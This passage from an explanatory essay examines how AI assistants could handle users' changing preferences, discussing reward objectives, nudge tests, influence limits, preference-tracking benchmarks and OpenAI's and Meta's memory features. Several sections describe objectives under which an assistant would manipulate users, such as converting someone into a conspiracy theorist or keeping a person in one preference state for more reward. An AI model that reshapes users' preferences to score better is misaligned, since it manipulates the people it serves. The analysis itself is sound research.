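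A defender of real-time reward could say that −100 is too mild, and that someone who dreads years as a conspiracy theorist should rate the first dose low enough to outweigh all those years. But if Bob may adjust his rating to get the result he wants, so may his converted self, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting. The defender could instead accept the numbers and say that conversion is better for Bob, but that requires the two outlooks' ratings to be on a common scale, which is as hard to establish here as it was for Vera.

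Initial reward fails in a different way with Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant could motivate him to start, but once he is living as a poet he will hate it and rate each step at −10. An assistant that serves his starting preferences will get him writing and keep him at it. After a hundred steps, his total will be about −1,000 by the preferences he has while writing.

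An assistant that ignores all later preferences can still change them. It has no direct reason to make Derek hate poetry, but giving his first self what it wants produces a second self who hates it. Final reward leads to a stranger policy, under which the assistant should encourage him until the last step and then stop. This is apparently because giving up poetry restores the ambition that makes him look back on the poems with approval.

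| Objective | Bob, starting as he is | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Keeps him writing |
| Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Keeps him writing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Keeps him writing |
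| Privileged reward | Depends on the preferences chosen | Depends on the preferences chosen |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob's conversion brings a gain only from the third step, which suggests that the danger grows with how far ahead an assistant plans. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for real-time reward. By their definition, an objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that is optimal for it makes the user's preferences develop differently than they would if the assistant did nothing. The definition includes side effects, so it covers Derek's case.

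Their theorem concerns a finite process with no chance in it and only two reward functions. The user starts with the first. One particular action, in a situation the assistant can reach, switches the user to the second, and nothing switches them back. Let $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ be an average reward per step that the assistant could achieve in the long run after the switch, and $\bar r_{\text{old}}$ the best long-run average it could achieve without one. If, for some positive number $\epsilon$,

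$$\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r_{\text{old}} > \epsilon,$$

then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the switch. The reason is simple. Getting to the switch has a fixed cost, however large, while the advantage afterwards keeps growing with every step. If changing someone costs 1,000 points and then gains one point a day, it has paid for itself in under three years.

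The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when the assistant stops, but the same arithmetic applies to him. The theorem also doesn't cover the other seven objectives.

Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some incentives and creates others. Suppose clickbait gives a user a moment's enjoyment and then leaves them disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that plans one step ahead will serve the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will take the disillusionment into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a system with a longer horizon may also learn to addict users because doing so serves its objective. Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial case in which influence is optimal when the horizon is an odd number of steps and never when it is even, much as Nadia's last self prefers the city after eleven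 months and the country after twelve.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but each time choose the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

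### How much of the conclusion is proved

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. The theorem proves part of the claim about unwanted influence for real-time reward. Otherwise the conclusion rests on small invented examples, in which the numbers determine what each objective recommends. One bad recommendation is enough to show that an objective *can* fail, but the examples don't show how often it would fail with real users.

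Carroll and colleagues label each recommendation acceptable or not, and they acknowledge that these labels are also a matter of judgement. In one case that is open to dispute, a user rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced would rate them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but influencing the user at every step except the last maximises real-time reward. Over ten steps that scores 185, while inaction throughout scores 50. Carroll and colleagues think the assistant should respect both selves' preference for inaction. Yet Pettigrew's cafeteria has a similar structure, and there it seemed obvious that you should take the pill that makes you love sorbet. The difference may be that in the cafeteria you choose the pill yourself.

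The charge of excessive caution depends on cases like Diana's. She is on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's numbers are the same, and his preferences change in the same way. So no objective that uses only the numbers and how actions change them can favour nudging Diana without also favouring converting Bob. This applies even to objectives that nobody has thought of yet, but it isn't a problem for someone who would treat the two cases alike.

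An assistant following constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD would leave Diana on the sofa, just as it would leave Bob and Derek alone. ParetoUD does sometimes allow the assistant to act. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think that remaining stuck is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD permits either.

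But ParetoUD gives a veto to every self that could come to exist, including those that never will. It forbids an assistant from teaching Bob to recognise bad arguments if the conspiracy theorist he might have become would have hated that. Bykvist objected to column totals for a similar reason. ParetoUD also favours whatever happens by default. Vera's selves disagree about the house, so an assistant following ParetoUD would let her keep it if she had done nothing, but would let a sale go through if she had already arranged one.

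### Nadia's assistant

Real-time reward gives Nadia's assistant a reason to keep her permanently in her odd-month state, since she would then get 36 points a year in the city instead of at most 30. The gain is at least half a point a month, so over enough years it would outweigh any one-time loss from changing her. The assistant could do this without a pill, by filling every February with good concerts and mentioning the country as little as possible.

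The other objectives lead the assistant to act differently when her preferences are convictions about where to live all year round. Under initial reward, the assistant tries to have her live in the city if she sets it up in January and in the country if she sets it up in February. If it relearns her preferences every month, it switches goals every month. Under final reward, it can keep her in the city and only has to make sure that she is in her odd-month frame of mind at the end, when she will rate the whole year at 36.

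Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward do better here. Under natural shifts reward, February is scored by the preferences Nadia would have had in February anyway, so the assistant gains nothing by fixing her in the odd-month state. Constrained real-time reward forbids the assistant from doing so. However, if Nadia grew tired of changing her mind and asked for help in settling, the assistant would get no credit for helping under natural shifts reward and wouldn't be allowed to help under constrained real-time reward.

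ParetoUD is not cautious enough. Suppose Nadia would stay in the city all year without the assistant, and its methods of persuasion don't lower the year's rating under either of her outlooks. The year then rates 36 under one outlook and 0 under the other, whether or not the assistant changes her preferences. Since neither rating falls, ParetoUD permits the change. It would permit this even if her even-month preferences disappeared, because the model rates what happens to Nadia and not what happens to her preferences.

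Multiplying the selves' scores instead of adding them would at least partly satisfy both outlooks. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) is mainly about groups, but one of its examples also divides people into selves. In this example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends. After every ten meals, it records how often each friend has had their favourite kind of food. Its final score is the product of all these numbers, as if each friend at each of those times were a separate person.

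If Nadia spends $k$ months of the year in the city, and her preferences are convictions, the product for her twelve monthly selves is

$$(3k)^6 \times \big(2(12-k)\big)^6$$

This is highest when $k = 6$, so she should divide the year equally. The 3 and the 2 don't affect the answer, so nobody has to compare the strengths of her two convictions. But multiplication still gives the assistant an incentive to change her. With six months in each place, six selves score 18 and six score 12. If the assistant could make all twelve love the city, every one of them would score 36. Klassen and colleagues warn that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI system a reason to manipulate people.

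### Averaging as a test for nudges

Pettigrew's averages can serve as a limit on influence instead of a target for it. A *nudge* is a change in how someone presents a choice that leaves all the options available, such as listing the healthy snacks first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would afterwards judge themselves better off, if they were informed and thinking clearly. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that this test goes wrong when the nudge changes people's values. The test is much like final reward, and the converted Bob would be glad of his conversion.

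Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers governments that might nudge people into parenthood. He first tries asking people both before and after the nudge, but simply asking which option they prefer isn't enough. His two examples use these values:

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
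| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, yet adopting would take them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12. Pettigrew's test therefore uses a weighted average of the values of the person's different selves. In both cases the person's values stay the same if they don't adopt, so not adopting scores 120 for the unhappy parent and 12 for the happy parent. If the present self has three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 for the unhappy parent, below 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. For the happy parent it scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, above 12, so the nudge is legitimate if the average also favours parenthood afterwards, with the weights the person has by then.

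The second result is less comfortable than the first, because it shows that Pettigrew's test can justify almost any nudge if the person later becomes attached enough to what they were nudged towards. He introduces the happy parent as someone the government seems to have no business nudging, but on these figures his test blocks the nudge only if the present self has about 97 per cent of the weight or more.

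The test does have an advantage over the eight objectives, because its weights add information that is missing from Bob's and Diana's numbers. If each self rates the whole run of $H$ steps and Bob's present self has a weight of $w$, constant exposure to conspiracy theories scores $100H(1-2w)$ and leaving him alone scores $10H$. Exposure therefore fails the first half of the test if $w$ is at least 0.45. Diana could give her tired self a weight below 0.45 and her energised self the rest, and the same numbers would then allow the trainer to nudge her. Pettigrew also thinks a person needn't give any weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and Bob might see the conspiracy theorist's values that way.

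The assistant would have to know these weights, and many people have never settled on any. In that case, Pettigrew requires strong evidence that, both before and after the nudge, the person would choose weights that favoured it. He rejects nudging people towards ends they wouldn't have set for themselves, because it would let governments shape what their citizens want. He suggests the same worry may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life. A company whose assistant advises people every day for years could well be such an actor.

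### Standards for assistants and limits on influence

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that an assistant should combine selves at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they accept that matching preferences works for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. For an assistant that helps someone over many years, they object that averaging across time-slices doesn't settle how much weight each slice should get and, following Korsgaard, that it ignores the person's practical unity. They would have the assistant follow the ideal of a *good assistant*, with standards that everyone with a stake could negotiate and agree on.

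This ideal gives a sensible answer to part of Alice's problem. A good human assistant might remind her of what she asked for earlier and check that she had changed her mind, but wouldn't spend weeks quietly persuading her to stop worrying about her health. We can see that without weighing her earlier and later selves against each other. But if she insists on the fast food, the ideal doesn't obviously settle whether the assistant should order it. People who disagree about whether the Russian's wife should keep her promise will probably also disagree about what a good assistant would do for Alice.

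Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on the model with changing reward functions. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and often welcome, and think ParetoUD would usually recommend doing nothing. Their assistant would pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it must not create too much conflict between the user's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
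- **Reflective endorsement:** the user, judging by the preferences they have at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** it must not move the user's preferences too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it must not make the factual beliefs behind the user's preferences less accurate.
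- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what the user wants, the more it should keep the user's options open.

Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob, because it relies on the last self, as final reward does. Epistemic integrity would probably protect him, since becoming a conspiracy theorist normally means acquiring false beliefs. It would still allow an assistant to get Diana off the sofa, because that doesn't require misleading her.

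Nadia is harder to protect. An assistant could make her love the city without telling her anything false, and she would endorse the result at the end of the year. Bounded influence is the limit most likely to stop this, but it can miss strong influence because Kanwal and Tran compare the user's *average* preferences under the assistant with their average under the baseline. If an assistant tossed a coin and then pushed a user hard in one of two opposite directions, the average could stay the same. The definition of influence that Carroll and colleagues use would detect this, because it compares the probabilities of every path the user's preferences might take.

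Even without the coin, the answer for Nadia depends on the size of the limits. If $D$ is the distance between her two outlooks, keeping her in the odd-month state moves her by $D$ in each of six months, or $6D$ over the year. The assistant is not allowed to do this if the monthly limit is below $D$ or the yearly limit is below $6D$. Kanwal and Tran don't specify either limit or how to measure the distance.

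## What an assistant can find out about a user's changing preferences

Nadia's assistant would have to know more than the distance between her two outlooks. The examples of Vera and Nadia included tables of numbers, but an assistant has no such table for a real user, and each rule needs different information about the user.

| Rule | Record of past preferences | Forecast of future ones | Strengths on one scale | What else it needs |
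|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow present preferences | No | No | No | Present wishes about other times |
| Hare's requirement | No | Yes | Yes | Which time each preference is about |
| Drop lapsed conditional wishes and combine the rest | Yes | Yes | If it combines by strength | Whether each wish was conditional |
| Years × strength | Yes | Yes | Yes | How long each preference lasts |
| Vote among selves | Yes | Yes | No | Where one self ends and the next begins |
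| Pettigrew's average | Yes | Yes, for each option | Yes | A weight for each self |
| Bykvist's diagonal rule | No | Yes, for each option | Yes | Whether the future attitudes would be authentic |

All except the last rule also need to know what the user wants now.

An assistant can keep a dated record of a user's choices from the day she starts using it, but it has to ask about anything earlier. It can also ask whether a wish is conditional on still being held, preferably while the user still has the wish, so that she doesn't have to answer from memory as Vera did. Any forecast of her future preferences is a guess, whether she or the assistant makes it, and estimates of how strong her preferences are are partly guesses too. Her choices between gambles can show how strongly she prefers one option today, but the assistant has to rely on her own judgement to compare that with the strength of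 her preferences ten years ago.

### What the user wants now

Even a current preference can be hard to establish, because people give different answers to the same question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient came with eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. People made 60 of these choices in each session. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients reordered so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

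On average, people changed their answers to the repeated questions between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Keswani and colleagues argue that this isn't just random noise, because answers were less stable on questions that people found hard and among people who took more of the facts into account. But someone with steady values who made occasional slips would also change her answer mostly on close calls. The researchers found better evidence of real change by fitting a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

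The researchers also trained AI models to predict participants' choices and tested them on choices left out of the training data. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of participants than for the most stable group, depending on the type of model. For the least stable group, predictions usually got worse as the training data got older.

An assistant should give a user's recent answers more weight if her values have changed, but less if she was only tired when she gave them. Her choices alone may not show which was the case. In a study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were saving effort. The researchers conclude that AI developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

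### Whether a model notices a change

An assistant with a full record of past conversations still has to work out which preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. One of them, a restaurant owner, likes to be comforted with stories after a breakup. She later comes to prefer step-by-step plans, after a fire at her restaurant and other events. She mentions the events but doesn't state the new preference. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model being tested has to pick the reply that suits her from a list of five. One of the wrong replies is a story, which fits her earlier preference.

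Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, answering 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. This is possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without seeing the history.

All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, but the average gap was only 2.7 points. When they were wrong, they chose the old preference 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly. Most of the excess came from questions that OpenAI's o3 had generated, where the figure was 38.2 per cent. On the questions from Gemini 3 Flash, which make up just over half of the benchmark, it was 24.6 per cent. Choosing old preferences therefore seems to be a fairly small part of the models' difficulty with these histories.

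The current version of the paper, from November 2026, adds results for two newer models on 200 of the questions:

| What the model used | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All six months of conversations | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

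Giving the models less to read didn't help them, but a sentence telling them about the change did. A real assistant could often get that information by asking the user. When she mentions a new job or a diagnosis, the assistant could ask whether she still wants it to help in the same ways.

Asking is also safer because a life event doesn't determine what someone will want afterwards. Li and colleagues showed three annotators a user's old preference and her messages about the event, and asked them to choose the new preference from five options. The majority picked the official answer on 86.7 per cent of 60 questions. On the others, the official answer comes only from the language model that generated the user's story.

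### Learning from likes and skipped posts

Most of what a system can observe about its users is less informative than a conversation. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates 200 users, based on more than a million real interactions with social media posts, with invented chats, messages and calendars added. Their dated histories cover 30 days. Only about 5 per cent of the signals are explicit, such as likes and comments. The rest are implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it, and someone who scrolls past may just be in a hurry.

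Jiang and colleagues therefore count something as a long-term preference only after twenty explicit signals or a hundred implicit ones. This is sensible for tastes in videos, but it measures how often a preference shows up in behaviour. It would miss a wish like Vera's, which she might have held for twenty years without doing anything an app could record.

In one test, the model answers a question after one of the user's short-term interests, such as planning a cruise, has expired, and the reply is checked for whether it still relies on that interest. GPT-5.5 did best when it kept written notes about the user and updated them as it read the history. It scored about 80 per cent, and 25.7 per cent of its replies used the outdated interest. The same model scored 56.9 per cent with Mem0, which stores short facts and retrieves those most similar to the question. With Mem0, 51.4 per cent of replies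 used the outdated interest, because a fact can be relevant to the question and still be out of date.

Written notes don't preserve past preferences well, though. At each update, the models dropped or reworded about 14 per cent of the lines in their notes. With notes of the standard length, about 17 per cent of the recorded content was gone by the end, even when reworded content was counted as kept. That loss may be harmless if only current preferences matter, but a rule that counts past preferences can't be applied to ones the assistant has deleted.

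### Forecasting one's own preferences

Li and colleagues also surveyed people, so that their simulated users' preferences would change about as often as real ones do. A group of 160 people completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale and predicted the ratings they would give in later surveys. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect.

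The researchers analysed 470 of these experiences that had taken place or were under way by the next survey. After 17.5 per cent of them, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. That share rises to 69.6 per cent if the threshold is one point and falls to 6.6 per cent if it is four. Some ratings might have moved anyway, and the researchers left out cancelled plans instead of using them as a comparison, so the estimate doesn't show how many of the changes the experiences caused. The participants were also unusual, since 87 per cent of them worked in data annotation or AI training.

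Li and colleagues released the forecasts for others to study but don't report how accurate they were. They do mention *projection bias*, the error that earlier research would lead one to expect. People with this bias expect their future tastes to be more like their present tastes than they will be. It is the usual explanation for why hungry office workers choose unhealthier snacks for the following week.

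A little projection bias could change what Vera does. Suppose her forecast lies a fraction $b$ of the way from what she will really want to what she wants now. She will really favour keeping the house with a strength of 1 a year, and she now favours selling it with a strength of 9, so she will predict that her later self favours keeping it with a strength of

$$(1-b)\times 1 + b\times(-9) = 1 - 10b$$

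If $b$ is more than 0.1, she will expect to want to be rid of the house for the last fifteen years too. Even if she counts her past wish in full, the case for keeping the house shrinks to

$$40 - 18 + 15(1-10b) = 37 - 150b$$

and she will sell if $b$ is more than about 0.25. Projection bias always pulls the forecast towards what the user wants when the assistant asks. A rule that is supposed to give her later selves a say may therefore end up mostly consulting her present self again.

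An assistant could try to correct for this by looking at how other people's preferences changed in similar situations, as Pettigrew did when he watched other people become parents. But this method is less reliable when a preference depends on the choice. If most police officers love their work, that may be because people who would have hated it never joined. Their experience would then be a poor guide to whether Aneri would come to love it.

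### The newest preference as the correct answer

Both HorizonBench and PersonaMem-v3 score models on the assumption that the user's newest preference is the one to follow. On HorizonBench, the old preference is a wrong answer by design. PersonaMem-v3 counts a reply as a serious failure if it relies on a preference that has expired or changed, or that the user has since contradicted.

This is reasonable for most of their questions. The restaurant owner's preference for how she is encouraged tonight is now-for-now, and she presumably never meant her taste for stories to bind her later self. But the scoring is questionable for Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food. If the assistant hesitated when she ordered some, it would be relying on a preference she had since contradicted. Someone who thinks the Russian's wife should keep her promise might want the assistant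 to rely on that earlier preference.

These benchmarks therefore measure whether a model can identify a user's present preference, which almost every rule for combining preferences requires. They don't test whether the assistant should follow that preference alone. Models trained to score well on them could learn to favor the present preference without anyone having argued that they should. Keswani and colleagues leave open whether AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else.

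### How OpenAI and Meta handle outdated preferences

The question is becoming practical because personal agents now act for millions of people. Meta's Muse can order groceries and call customer service for its users (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). In December 2026, OpenAI made its agents, called Dots, available to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, 2026).

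A dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user. In *Dreaming*, OpenAI admits that memories saved by its older system tended to become outdated, and it lists staying current as one of three aims for the new one. For example, after a user's trip to Singapore, the system should record the trip as past and stop recommending restaurants there. Old memories could also contradict one another, according to an OpenAI explanation quoted by the technology site Thurrott, such as one that the user was training for a marathon and another that she had sprained her ankle. OpenAI reports that in its own tests the new system does substantially better on questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed.

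The trip and the sprained ankle change the user's circumstances, but neither example involves someone who now wants the opposite of what she once asked for. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can tell ChatGPT that something it remembers is outdated, or ask it not to mention a subject again. They can also write *custom instructions*, which guide ChatGPT directly and are separate from anything it infers about them. But the page doesn't explain what happens when a later request conflicts with a custom instruction, and it describes no way for users to make an instruction binding on their later selves. The user's present self also controls dots. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users decide what a dot may do on its own, and can redirect it as it works or pause it at any time.

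Some versions of ChatGPT keep a history of changes to saved memories, which is closer to the dated record that other rules need. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse builds continuously updated dossiers on its users. An agent that kept every old entry with its date could consider a user's past preferences, but its company would then hold years of abandoned wishes that users might want deleted.

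### Asking the user to set a policy

An assistant could avoid some of this guesswork by asking users in advance how it should handle their changes of mind. When Alice asks it to refuse fast food, it could ask whether her wish is conditional on her still caring about her health, and what she would have to do to cancel it. She could also choose the weights for Pettigrew's average, but the assistant would still need to know the preferences themselves and how their strengths compare.

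A waiting period could help to separate real changes from passing ones. Suppose a user gives an answer she doesn't really mean 20 per cent of the time, and these slips are independent. If the assistant acts on a new preference only when she expresses it on three separate days, the chance that all three answers are slips is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The chance is higher if the slips have a common cause, such as a bad week. A waiting period would do little for Nadia. One much shorter than a month would still let her switch every month, and one longer than a month would leave her wherever she was when she set the policy, because neither preference would last long enough to count as a change.

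A policy can also reduce the need for forecasts. A user who doesn't know what she will want could tell the assistant to prefer options she can easily reverse. Vera can't do this because her decision about the house will be final.

However, the policy would itself reflect the preferences of whichever self set it. If nobody can change it, the assistant serves the user's starting self, as it would under initial reward. If the user can change it whenever she likes, the assistant serves her present self, and Alice can cancel her policy in the same message as her burger order. Alice could require a week's notice for any change, but then the self who set that rule has decided how much power later selves get. Projection bias makes the problem worse, because people who expect their preferences to stay the same will see little reason to protect a later self who disagrees.

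Nadia's assistant could ask her in both January and February, and adopt only the policies that she accepts both times. She might well agree in both months to limit how often she moves. Asking her in both months works because each of her outlooks keeps coming back, so the assistant can consult it again. Vera's assistant could have asked her about the house ten years ago, and it can ask her today, but it can't ask the self who will live through the last fifteen years until after she has made her choice.
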